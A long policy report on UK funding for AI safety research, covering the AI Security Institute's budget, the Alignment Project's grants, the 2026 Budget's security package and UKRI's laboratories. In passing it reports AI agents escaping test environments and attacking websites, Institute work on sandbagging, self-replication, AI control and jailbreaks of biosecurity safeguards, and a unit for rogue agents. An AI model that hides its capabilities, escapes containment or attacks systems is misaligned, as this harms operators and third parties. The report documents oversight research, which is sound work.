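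In May 2026, the News Times feature *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* put the government's backing for the Institute at £360m. That total equals £240m plus the £120m that Healey announced five months later, so it is easy to misread as including both.

On any of these readings, the Institute is well funded by international standards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10m (£7.5m) in 2026, according to News Times. That is about an eighth of the Institute's budget before the increase.

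### What the Institute spends it on

Staff are the easiest cost to estimate. The Institute has more than 100 researchers. At the £200,000 each assumed earlier for the Taskforce, 100 of them would cost £20m a year, or a third of £60m. This excludes managers, policy specialists and recruiters.

*Our 2025 year in review*, by the Institute's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), describes some of the staff's work. They test models for skills in hacking, biology and chemistry. In 2025 they also built a set of tests for early signs that a model could copy itself, and tried ways to detect "sandbagging", in which a model hides how capable it is.

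Some of this work needs a lot of computing power, and the Institute has reserved time on the public supercomputers. That time does not appear to come out of its £60m, so its resources are larger than its budget. It may still have to pay for commercial computing when it needs a particular chip or a company's own system.

Other work involves paying outsiders. The Institute's study of how AI persuades people, published in *Science*, had over 76,000 participants. At an assumed £2 each, they would have cost more than £150,000, nearly as much as the largest systemic safety grant. The Institute also worked with the security company Grey Swan on attacks against AI agents and found 62,000 vulnerabilities. Beaumont did not give the cost of either project.

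The Institute has released more free software since Inspect, including tools for running tests in isolated environments, cybersecurity tests, and experiments on controlling an AI system that may be working against its operators.

### How much leaves as grants

Like the Taskforce, the Institute publishes no accounts of its own, so any figure for the share of its budget spent on grants is an estimate based on the totals of its schemes.

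The estimate covers the three financial years from April 2025 to March 2028, when most of the grants announced by early 2026 should be paid. The Institute's budget for those years, before the £120m, is £186m, made up of £66m for one year and £60m for each of the other two.

Three schemes count towards the grants. The £4m of systemic safety grants ran for a year from February 2025, so about £3.3m fell within the period. The Challenge Fund was worth £5m, but the amount awarded is unknown. The Alignment Project had grown to about £27m by early 2026, including contributions from companies and other funders.

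| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants | £3.3m | £3.3m | £3.3m |
| Challenge Fund | None | £2.5m | £5m |
| Alignment Project, from the Institute's budget | £13.5m | £20.3m | £27m |
| Total | £16.8m | £26.1m | £35.3m |
| Share of £186m | 9% | 14% | 19% |

The low estimate assumes the Challenge Fund made no awards and the Institute supplied half of the Alignment Project's money. The high estimate assumes the Institute paid for everything. The middle estimate counts half of the Challenge Fund and three-quarters of the Alignment Project, but both fractions are guesses. A new round of grants before March 2028 would raise all three estimates, and late payments would lower them.

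On the middle estimate, the Institute spends nearly £9m a year on grants, about a seventh of a £60m budget. Researchers' pay takes another £20m, leaving about £30m for computing, contracts and other staff. UK universities receive less than the £9m because the Institute also funds companies, non-profits and researchers abroad.

The £120m will reduce grants' share of the budget unless grants grow too. If £40m of it arrives in 2027/28, the three-year budget rises to £226m, and the share going to the £26m of grants falls from 14 per cent to under 12 per cent.

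### Why Healey added money

The Budget came after several incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, including attacks by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government health statistics website. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

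The PHP flaws are a better explanation for the mood of Budget week than for the £120m, which ministers announced only two days later. The trade body techUK had already asked for more money for the Institute in its Budget submission, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026). In a speech on 12 October, Narayan had also given the Institute a new job, working with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the culture department on how to respond to and contain rogue agents.

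Ministers continued to describe security as a condition of growth. Professional Security (2026) reports that the Budget document called AI's opportunities profound but said that "these can only be realised if it is trusted and secure". Healey promised the Commons "a British way to seize opportunities and guard against the risks", according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). Narayan, who still used the older word "safety", wanted Britain to lead the world in "AI safety and security".

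### The rest of the security package

techUK put the Budget's spending on AI security at more than £415m. The Institute's £120m is the second largest item. The largest is £165m for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, of which £100m is for a laboratory and £65m for monitoring biological threats and developing treatments and other countermeasures.

| Item | Sum | Who will run it | Openings for universities |
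|---|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | A new independent non-profit | Research partnerships; no host or grant competition announced |
| Monitoring and medical countermeasures | £65m | Not stated; three government agencies belong to the wider initiative | None announced |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60m | Government with the cybersecurity industry | Possibly a £25m challenge fund |
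| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | NCSC | None; a government centre |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Not stated | None announced |

The laboratory offers universities the most. The government's description of it, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, lists academic institutions among its partners and promises "deep research collaborations". Academics will sit on its scientific advisory committee. The laboratory will start with early detection of outbreaks and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Most of this work is biology done with AI. Testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen is closer to narrow AI safety, but ministers did not include it in the laboratory's first tasks.

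The laboratory could also draw people away from universities. The government wants it to attract "leading industry and academic technical talent" and to work at the speed of a company. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200m in credits for their models and computing, and access to some of their most capable systems. A university biologist would find those resources hard to match on an ordinary grant.

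The Cyber Shield is a plan to defend the country's networks with AI agents. Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* describes the NCSC's idea of "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" ones that defend against attacks as they happen. HM Treasury says the £25m challenge fund is for "UK AI and cyber security innovators". A university computer security group might qualify, alone or with a company, but the phrase suggests that officials mainly had companies in mind.

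The £70m centre will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. A new NCSC centre in Manchester will train government cyber and AI experts. Both are for the government's own work. A university may win a contract to teach at the Manchester centre, but neither centre offers research grants.

The £40m agentic security unit is the least certain item. Professional Security's report on the Budget says the unit will investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", but it does not appear in the Treasury's release or techUK's list. The same report gives £154m for strengthening cyber defences. If that sum includes the £60m shield and the £70m centre, only £24m is left, so at least part of the unit's £40m appears to be separate.

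The unit's work is close to alignment research because its staff will investigate AI agents that acted without authorisation. They will need to know how an agent escaped and what it did next, whereas alignment researchers want to know why it tried to escape. University groups could learn a lot from the unit's records if it shared them.

The Sovereign AI Unit also received money for a scheme that buys new products from companies, including products for AI security and assurance. HM Treasury put the funding at £60m, while techUK put it at £80m. A university could take part only through a spin-out company or as a supplier to another organisation. The government's plan for independent checks on AI systems, which techUK is helping to deliver, received no budget of its own.

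### Inside the Institute or in universities

The best argument for keeping the money inside the Institute is its access to unreleased models. In spring 2026 the Institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Claude Mythos, according to News Times. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. By comparison, the Challenge Fund took up to eight weeks to decide on a proposal, even on its faster terms.

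Secrecy is another reason. In 2025 the Institute's staff attacked the safeguards against biological misuse on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new jailbreaks that worked on almost any request. A company has to fix such problems before anyone publishes them, and it can agree to a delay more easily with one government team than with 20 university departments that need to publish.

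The Institute can also pay people more than universities can. A university must usually fit a grant-funded post into its own pay scale, and can offer it only for as long as the grant lasts.

The Institute could easily lose its access to new models. In September 2026 Donald Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had tested them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026). By 12 October the Institute was testing again, and its models included Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported. No British law prevents this from happening again. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that Narayan's October plans contained "no obligation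 on AI developers".

University groups that study open-weight models would have lost nothing in September. This is a practical argument for grants, because a country that funds such work alongside research that needs permission from a company or foreign government can continue some research if that permission is withdrawn.

Academics also have weaker ties to the AI companies than the Institute does. The Institute publishes joint research with Google DeepMind, whose models it tests, and the new laboratory will depend on credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Clifford, who wrote the Action Plan and advised the prime minister on AI until June 2025, now leads international affairs at Anthropic. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that he applauded the government's "foresight" in opening the laboratory. The Institute's results would be easier to trust if outside researchers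 could repeat its published work, though these ties don't prove that any test was too lenient.

The Institute hires people who already know how to do research, so it relies on others to train them. A tenth of the new money, £12m, would pay for 60 grants of £200,000. It would instead pay for a doctoral centre with 50 alignment students, at the 2023 round's cost per student, with about £2m left over.

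Universities seem to have plenty of research ideas. Beaumont wrote that the Institute's outside programmes attracted "thousands of proposals" in 2025, far more than it could fund. Many were presumably weak, and supervising each grant takes staff time that could otherwise go to testing. But the Institute had only about 100 researchers of its own, who would probably find fewer new ideas without outside help.

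The Institute needs most of its original £60m a year for work that universities cannot do. The case for grants is much stronger for the new £120m, because the testing team already existed and outside research had fallen behind it. HM Treasury said the new money was for testing, research and technical standards, and did not mention grants. If the Institute gave outside researchers one pound in seven of it, the same share as before, they would receive about £17m. The most likely route for such grants is the Alignment Project, which already has a second round planned.

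### Funding record

- Announced: £695m, made up of £360m for the Institute (£240m in 2025 and £120m in 2026) and £335m for the rest of the Budget's security package. This leaves out the £66m for 2025/26 and the companies' credits.
- Traceable to universities: unknown; none of the 2026 package has a named university recipient.
- Narrow AI safety: unknown, but probably most of the Institute's £360m; little or none of the other £335m.

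## The Alignment Project and its planned second round

The Institute opened its largest grant scheme, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025, five months after it changed its name. It began with over £15m, three times the size of the Challenge Fund, and was only for research on alignment and control. According to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), Kyle wanted research to ensure that the technology was "behaving in our interests". Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time".

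This was a lot of money for a small field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work, had put about $12m (£9m) into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was also Transformer's main funder.

### What a university group could get

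Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m, and the funders would consider larger ones. Researchers at universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world could apply. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, published by the Institute, encouraged applications from specialists and from people "just beginning to explore" the subject.

The fund paid 100 per cent of eligible costs, including salaries, compared with UKRI's usual 80 per cent. However, the Institute excluded training, equipment meant to outlast the project, and overheads that did not directly support the research. It also paid monthly in arrears.

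The rules disadvantaged junior researchers. A project leader needed an employment contract lasting the whole grant, which ruled out most PhD students. Grants could fund doctoral work within the project but not a full four-year PhD. The AI Security Institute said a grant would end if its leader moved to another university, so applying was risky for researchers on fixed-term contracts.

Davidson (2025) reported in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* that Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered up to £5m in cloud computing credits. Split equally among the 60 projects that eventually won, the full £5m would give each about £83,000. At the price assumed earlier for computing time, that would cover one run of the £52,800 experiment on deceptive models and leave about £30,000.

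The planned length of the projects worried academics. The Institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the fund in general. One applicant pointed out that starting within two weeks of a decision left no time to recruit. Officials replied that applicants could include recruitment in their timetables, and they seem to have been flexible about length too. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, announced a two-year DSIT grant to support five full-time researchers studying whether AI models can detect when they are being tested.

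### The application, step by step

The dates below come from the guidance and from the Institute's *How to apply*.

| Step | What it involved | Planned date in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | Up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on outputs and 200 on the budget | By 10 September |
| First decision | Institute staff assessed each proposal | 17 September |
| Work with a research sponsor | A member of staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans | Four weeks |
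| Full application | Complete proposal and detailed budget | By 15 October |
| Final decision | A panel made recommendations and a selection board decided | 5 to 19 November |
| Start | First meeting with the Institute | Within two weeks of signing |

On this timetable, successful applicants would have waited eight to ten weeks between the first deadline and the final decision. As a rough comparison, successful applicants to two UKRI competitions waited longer between the deadline for initial bids and the public announcement, about five months for Responsible AI UK's keystone projects and about eight months for the 2023 doctoral training centres.

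The Alignment Project was slower in practice. Ministers announced the grants on 20 February 2026, more than five months after the deadline, so it was no faster than the keystone competition by that measure. Some winners knew earlier, since the ELLIS Institute announced its grant on 10 February.

The help from a sponsor, which the Challenge Fund had also offered, was a bigger difference from a typical EPSRC competition. An economist new to AI could get four weeks of advice from someone who had worked in the field. The sponsor could also steer the project towards the Institute's interests, though the Institute barred sponsors from the final panel so they could not favour proposals they had helped to write.

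### A research agenda for several departments

The Institute asked how to control AI systems that try to take dangerous actions, and how to design systems that do not try to. The Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides these questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. According to the UK AISI introduction to the agenda, staff deliberately chose areas that they thought AI safety researchers underrated.

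Complexity theorists, for example, study how much computation a problem requires and when a weak checker can verify the answer of a much stronger system. Their methods are relevant to "debate", a proposed training technique in which AI systems argue against each other and a less capable judge picks the winner. Learning theorists study what a system will learn from its training and whether it will behave the same way in a new setting. Cognitive scientists study how people make judgements, which are used to train and supervise AI. The agenda also covered economics, information theory and cryptography.

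Much of this suits universities because a mathematician, for example, can work on a proof without a supercomputer or access to an unreleased model. Unlike the Taskforce's 2023 partnerships, the Alignment Project gave academics a reason to apply with skills they already had.

Non-technical proposals were also eligible if they addressed the two questions. A project on data privacy or computer security needed a link to AI safety and security risks. The group in the earlier example, which wanted to study bias in hiring tools, would have had little chance unless it treated bias as a case of a model pursuing the wrong goal.

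### Sixty projects in eight countries

The Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60 of them. The overall success rate was about 7 per cent, close to that of the systemic safety grants.

Research sponsors, who were government staff, rejected seven in every eight applications in the first assessment, judging them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. The sponsors had planned to finish in a week, although they had almost a million words to read if every applicant used the full word limits. Expert reviewers and a "moderation board" then chose among the 101 remaining applications. The published rules gave ministers no part in the choice.

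The Institute highlighted three of the winners:

- Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. One of their questions is how to use an AI system's memory to shape its behaviour, since a developer can make a system forget, which no employer can do to an employee.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. They hope it will let developers predict what kind of model they will get, and steer training away from misaligned ones.
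- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow their reasoning.

The grant to LawZero raises a possible conflict of interest, because Bengio is also one of the fund's expert advisers. The Institute asked the advisers to guide the fund's direction and research focus, which need not include judging applications, and it had promised to consider conflicts of interest when assessing applications. However, it did not state in the announcement that Bengio had played no part in LawZero's award.

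None of the three projects is British. At least eight awards went to teams in the United States, Canada and Germany. The Institute published a list of the winners, but neither its announcement of the results nor DSIT's gave the number at British universities or their share of the money. If the whole £27m went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. At that average, ten British university projects would receive about £4.5m in total.

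### Whose money it is

By February 2026 the fund had grown from £15m to £27m. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the £27m as "now available". The Institute later wrote that it had awarded all £27m, and Irving and his colleagues have since called the fund a £30m project.

The backers have published only some of their contributions.

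| Source | Backers | Known contribution |
|---|---|---|
| UK public bodies | The Institute, UKRI and ARIA | No figure given |
| Other governments | Canada's AI Safety Institute, with the research organisation CIFAR; Australia's AI Safety Institute | Up to C$1m (about £0.5m) from Canada |
| Technology companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and AWS | £5.6m from OpenAI; up to £5m in credits from AWS |
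| Charities and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures | No figure given |

Subtracting the money from OpenAI and Canada from the £27m leaves at most about £21m from the UK government, or about £16m if the £27m also includes the AWS credits. The high estimate of the Institute's spending on grants is therefore too high, because it counts the whole fund as the Institute's money. With a contribution of £21m, the estimate falls from 19 per cent of the Institute's budget to about 16 per cent.

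The fund works more like a shared application system than a single budget. Each backer could score applications by its own criteria and issue its own grant agreement. Canada reserved its contribution for Canadian research. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that two of its researchers would each receive $165,000 for one year through CIFAR's programme, which also funded two projects in Toronto.

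Britain set no such condition, and some of DSIT's money went abroad, for example to the ELLIS Institute. Funding work abroad makes sense if the aim is to solve alignment, because a British hospital or power station benefits from a good method wherever someone invents it. But a group in Sheffield or Cardiff had to compete for British public money against Stanford and MIT, while British researchers could not compete for Canada's share. International competition probably improved the research but may have done less to build up the field in the UK.

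### AI companies as funders

OpenAI gave about a fifth of the £27m. It also develops some of the models whose risks the researchers study, as do Anthropic and Microsoft. A company could gain if research made its products look safe and lose if research showed that its methods were failing. Academics hoping for another grant might avoid research that could reveal such failures, even if nobody asked them to. After the rename, Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute had already argued that evaluation should be insulated from partnerships with industry.

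OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not "influence the existing process" and only increased the number of vetted projects the fund could support. The dates support this, since applicants were due to submit their full proposals in October, four months before OpenAI announced its contribution. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer the grant.

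OpenAI's assurance covers only its own money, though. Anthropic and AWS had backed the fund from the start, under rules that let each backer apply its own criteria. Neither is known to have used its criteria to favour or block a project. The advisory board also included Sydney Levine, who works at Google DeepMind.

Under the terms, restrictions on publishing would depend on the funder and the project, so an academic could not be sure in advance of being free to publish an awkward result. Researchers would own what they invented, but would have to give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence that it could pass on to others. In principle, this would let the Institute share a new alignment method with the companies, which could be useful because a method helps nobody if developers do not adopt it.

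There is also a good case for taking the money. Companies create much of the risk and can afford to help pay for reducing it. OpenAI argued that its researchers had no advantage in many kinds of exploratory work, and that the field needed ideas that might not fit any company's plans. Giving through a government fund also leaves OpenAI with less influence over researchers than a direct grant would, because the Institute chose the subjects and ran the competition.

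Judging by the dates, OpenAI is unlikely to have influenced the first round. The Institute's dependence on a company's money is a greater risk than interference by that company. If the Institute needs one company to provide a fifth of a future fund, that company can shrink the fund by not giving again.

### No second round in 2026

Ministers announced the first grants at an AI summit in India. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, said safety had to be "baked into" AI from the outset, and Narayan called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". DSIT promised a second round "due to open this summer", and so did the Institute. In March the Institute was still telling academics, on its research priorities page, to expect applications to reopen in summer 2026.

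By 13 August the plan had changed. The Institute wrote on its page *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It expected to run other academic grant programmes, but gave no subject, budget or date for them, and no reason for the change.

This mattered most to the roughly 740 applicants rejected in the first round. The Institute had told them they could revise their proposals and reapply in a later round. A university that had kept a researcher on in the hope of a summer competition now had to find the salary elsewhere.

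### Irving's move to Resolution

Several of the people who ran the fund had left by the time the Institute posted its notice. In June 2026 Irving and others from the Institute's alignment team, including Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, founded a non-profit research organisation, first called Sequent and then Resolution. More of their colleagues joined them. They partnered with people from Timaeus, a non-profit that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn. Resolution will have a large office in Berkeley, California, and some staff will work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

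The founders argue that AI companies mostly test their systems and fix the faults they find, which gives little reason to expect good behaviour in untested situations. They want to combine theory with experiments and use AI to automate much of the research. They also argue that if superintelligence arrives within a few years, researchers in separate small groups will exchange ideas too slowly to help.

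They also considered joining an AI company, which would have given them easier access to models. They gave two reasons for staying independent. The first was "We might need to yell", meaning that if they found only obstacles to alignment, they could more easily say so loudly from outside. The second was that they thought safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches. Both reasons also support funding university research.

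In July Resolution received a grant of $160m (about £119m) from Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108m is the base grant, and the other $52m depends on hiring and computing needs. The base grant alone is worth about £81m, three times the £27m that the Alignment Project divided among 60 projects. Resolution and Coefficient Giving went from their first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks.

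British universities may gain little directly from Resolution, which has a small budget for grants to other groups but mainly plans to hire. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and promises pay well above academic norms. Its founders admit that they may worsen the shortage of experienced alignment researchers and that they do not plan to train early-career ones. University safety groups could therefore lose senior researchers to Resolution and still have to train junior ones.

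Irving's departure would certainly have made another round harder to run, because every shortlisted applicant needs a sponsor who understands the research. But the loss of the team may not fully explain why the second round fell through. The Institute still had over 100 technical staff and expected to run other grant programmes, which would also need assessors.

A shortage of money is an equally plausible explanation. If the first round used up the whole £27m, a second round would have needed new contributions, and the Institute's own budget had fallen in April. Burnham's abolition of DSIT in July may have added to the difficulty, because applicants to the first round had used the department's funding website. All three explanations fit the dates, but the Institute has not confirmed any of them.

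The Alignment Project had been the obvious way to pass some of Healey's extra £120m to academics. The notice, which came ten weeks before he announced that money, ruled out a similar programme only for 2026, so the money could still pay for a 2027 round or a successor under another name.

### Funding record

- Announced: £27m, made up of £15m in July 2025 and £12m in February 2026. At most about £21m of this is UK public money.
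- Traceable to universities: unknown; the Institute names the winners, but its announcement gives no total for British universities.
- Narrow AI safety: the full £27m, including grants to companies, non-profits and researchers abroad.

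## UKRI's AI strategy and the two fundamental research laboratories

UKRI published its first AI strategy on 19 February 2026, the day before ministers announced the Alignment Project's winners. The strategy covers more than £1.6bn over four years, about 60 times the Alignment Project's £27m. UKRI had already allocated nearly all of this money. It gave no figure for safety research. In June it announced the strategy's first major investment, up to £60m for two university laboratories that will try to build new kinds of AI. Some of their aims overlap with those of safety researchers, but neither is a safety laboratory.

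### How the growth agenda reached the research councils

UKRI used to give each of its seven research councils an overall budget. In December 2025 it began dividing its money into four "buckets" instead, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025). The buckets cover curiosity-driven research, the priorities of government and society, support for innovative companies, and the facilities and skills that all three need. For subjects that interest several councils, such as AI, UKRI will run one programme across the organisation, according to its *2026 budget allocations*.

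Two months earlier, DSIT had tied its research budget to economic growth, the Industrial Strategy and the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Under the new system, those aims had a separate funding bucket. AI's share of that bucket will rise from 15 per cent in 2026/27 to 32 per cent in 2029/30, according to CaSE, which campaigns for science and engineering.

UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* shows the curiosity-driven bucket staying at about £3.6bn a year throughout. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, that is a real cut of about 6 per cent by 2029/30, although UKRI is also moving some existing grants into other buckets. An alignment group can usually choose its own subject in a curiosity-driven competition, but to win money for government priorities it has to fit a theme chosen by others.

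### Six priorities without budgets

UKRI set six priorities in the strategy. All but one include something a safety or ethics researcher might use.

| Priority | Closest promise to safety |
|---|---|
| Technology development | Research on AI that can explain itself or that keeps a person involved in decisions |
| AI transforming research | None |
| Skills and talent | Better careers for ethics specialists |
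| Innovation and adoption | Independently checked AI for infrastructure, intelligence and cyber defence |
| Responsible and trustworthy AI | Research on assurance, safety, explainability and bias |
| Data and infrastructure | Fairer access to public computing power |

Charlotte Deane, who heads EPSRC and is responsible for UKRI's AI programme, wrote in the foreword that UKRI had a duty to ensure that AI was "deployed safely and effectively". She named alignment and malicious use among the issues UKRI would have to understand. Neither appears as a research subject under the six priorities.

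The priority on responsible AI mostly continues the work of Responsible AI UK. UKRI wants regulated sectors, such as medicine, to have tested AI systems with "demonstrable safety, fairness and accountability" by 2031. It also promised tools and training to help all its AI projects develop AI responsibly. It said it would make the tools and training compulsory "where appropriate", but did not say when that would be.

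UKRI gave no sum for any of the six priorities, so the amount for safety can't be compared with the £1.6bn. It promised a delivery plan, and the final allocations depend on such plans, according to National Technology News' *UKRI commits £1.6bn in first AI strategy*.

A competition that opened in August 2026 is the closest thing to a dedicated budget line for safety so far. UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) offered £12.05m for high-risk basic research on explainable AI, with a deadline of 20 October. Grants were capped at £602,500, so the money would pay for 20 projects of the maximum size. An interpretability group could have applied under a heading that described its work, and EPSRC particularly welcomed early- and mid-career researchers. Even if safety groups received the whole sum, it would be less than 1 per cent of £1.6bn.

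### How much was new

Very little of the £1.6bn was new in February. UKRI's allocations the previous December already included over £1.5bn for AI, according to the University of Cambridge's *UKRI Unveils Record £38.6 Billion Investment Plan with New ‘Bucket’ Funding Model*. The difference may just be rounding. UKRI said the money came from the Spending Review settlement.

Under the strategy, UKRI will also deliver up to £423m that ministers had announced separately: the £137m for AI in science and £286m for cloud computing and the Cambridge supercomputer. This money is probably part of the £1.6bn, because that total includes work UKRI does for DSIT. If all of it is, about £1.2bn is left for everything else. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* also includes the £137m in the £2bn for the Action Plan, so adding up the totals from the science strategy, the Action Plan and UKRI's strategy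 would probably count the £137m three times.

### A competition in four weeks

On 4 March, ministers invited universities to bid for a single Fundamental AI Research Lab, with up to £40m in funding over six years. EPSRC ran the competition quickly.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2026 | Competition announced |
| 16 March | Universities declare that they intend to bid |
| 31 March | Applications close |
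| 16–17 April | Panel interviews bidders |
| 1 May | Planned start |
| 23 June | Ministers announce two winners |
| Autumn 2026 | Assessment of both laboratories |
| February 2027 | Planned decision on the rest of the money |

EPSRC told universities with which it has a strategic relationship about the competition a week before it opened, according to UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment Form* (2026). That still gave them only about five weeks to plan a £40m laboratory. Lead bidders needed a long record in fundamental AI and evidence that they could attract industrial partners, so a small safety group could realistically take part only by joining a larger consortium.

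The £40m had three parts. According to UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, the winner would receive up to £6m for its first 18 months of research and up to £1.9m to train at least ten PhD students. It could then apply for up to £32m for another five years. UKRI would pay 80 per cent of the research costs, so a university group that received the full £38m in research funding would have to find another £9.5m.

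Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind and one of DSIT's AI ambassadors, was to chair the panel, according to the UK government's *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*. She was well placed to judge which ideas companies were neglecting, though her employer had an interest in the field's direction.

Bidders had up to 500 words to discuss ethics and responsible research, including the risk of misuse or accidental harm. This criterion was secondary to the quality of the vision and the team. UKRI planned to examine responsible research in more depth at the autumn assessment, after choosing the winners.

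### Reliability in March, adoption in June

When ministers opened the competition, they said the laboratory could tackle "hallucinations, short memory and unpredictability", and they hoped for more accurate, transparent and trustworthy AI. But bidders did not have to work on any of this. The only research priority in UKRI's formal call was "novel fundamental AI development" in areas that commercial laboratories were not pursuing. The call's stated aims were a UK stake in the next generation of AI, more talent and research capacity, and investment from abroad.

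By June, Narayan was promising AI that was "cheaper, more practical and easier to adopt". The UK government still promised more dependable systems in its announcement, *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, but ministers now presented reliability mainly as a reason for businesses and public services to use AI.

They also raised the total to £60m and the number of laboratories from one to two. An equal split would give each £30m, a quarter less than the single winner could have received. UKRI will initially give each about £8m, so up to £44m of the £60m depends on the autumn assessment. The six years also run beyond March 2030, when UKRI's current budget ends.

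### SOFAIR

David Barber of UCL directs the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab, with partners at Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh. His team wants to design open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, possibly including ordinary home computers. Most current models share a few basic designs and need large data centres for training. SOFAIR's computer scientists, mathematicians, statisticians and neuroscientists will look for alternatives.

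The laboratory grew partly out of the generative AI hub that EPSRC funded in 2024. Barber, who also directs the hub, said its experience had "greatly enhanced" the bid (Niven, *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible*).

SOFAIR's aims are closer to safety than ministers' comments suggest. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI* lists reasoning, awareness of uncertainty, and explainability as weaknesses of current systems that the laboratory wants to address. The partners include Yarin Gal, the Taskforce's former research director. In the University of Edinburgh's *School of Informatics researchers part of new research lab*, Mirella Lapata, who works on language systems, hoped for AI that was "more reliable, more transparent, and more widely accessible".

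### BOLD

Jakob Foerster of Oxford directs the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab, with colleagues at UCL and Imperial. He argued that the UK could not win by trying to outspend the largest technology companies, and wanted AI that was more efficient, more open and "better aligned with human needs". The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) describes three strands of research.

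The first concerns backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network. After the network gives an answer, the computer works backwards through its layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error, then adjusts them all. BOLD will look for methods that need less memory, energy and computing power and make systems more stable. Its other researchers will train AI to work with people, for instance as a "co-scientist" that suggests and tests hypotheses, and develop robots that learn from limited data.

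Antoine Cully leads Imperial's part, which Ntumba describes as going beyond large language models in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*. According to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call*, the chipmaker AMD has agreed to explore providing BOLD with computing resources, and the companies Iconic and Lendable are paying for postgraduate places. Kedar Pandya, EPSRC's director of strategy, called BOLD a "once-in-a-decade opportunity".

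### Whether reliable AI is safety research

There is a reasonable argument that it is. An AI system is easier to supervise if it can detect when it might be wrong. An agent unsure whether it may delete a file, for example, could stop and ask. A faithful explanation of a model's reasoning might also reveal that the model was deceiving its user. Changing how models learn could prevent faults that companies currently find only by testing, and sometimes miss.

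The opposing argument is that reliability is mainly a capability. A model that makes fewer mistakes can work for longer without help, whether it is designing a vaccine or attacking a hospital's network. A more reliable model with the wrong goal will also pursue that goal more effectively. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their products reliable, so public money may add less there than in research on deception.

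BOLD's work on open-ended learning, in which a system keeps finding new problems and solutions, raises this concern more sharply. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues that any superhuman AI must have this ability, and that people will need open-ended discovery to manage the risks of such a system. Clune warned of "unique safety issues" with open-ended algorithms in his lecture slides, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*. One difficulty is that testers cannot list in advance everything a system might invent.

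Reliability research most clearly counts as AI safety in the narrow sense when it would also reduce the danger from a capable model with the wrong goal. Reducing the model's factual errors would not lessen that danger, but getting a trustworthy account of its reasoning might. The table applies this test to the laboratories' aims.

| Aim | Laboratory | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning | SOFAIR | Mainly capability |
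| Awareness of uncertainty | SOFAIR | Responsible AI; narrow AI safety if it helps people control frontier models |
| Explainability | SOFAIR | Responsible AI or narrow AI safety, depending on the project |
| Use of ordinary hardware | SOFAIR | None of the three |
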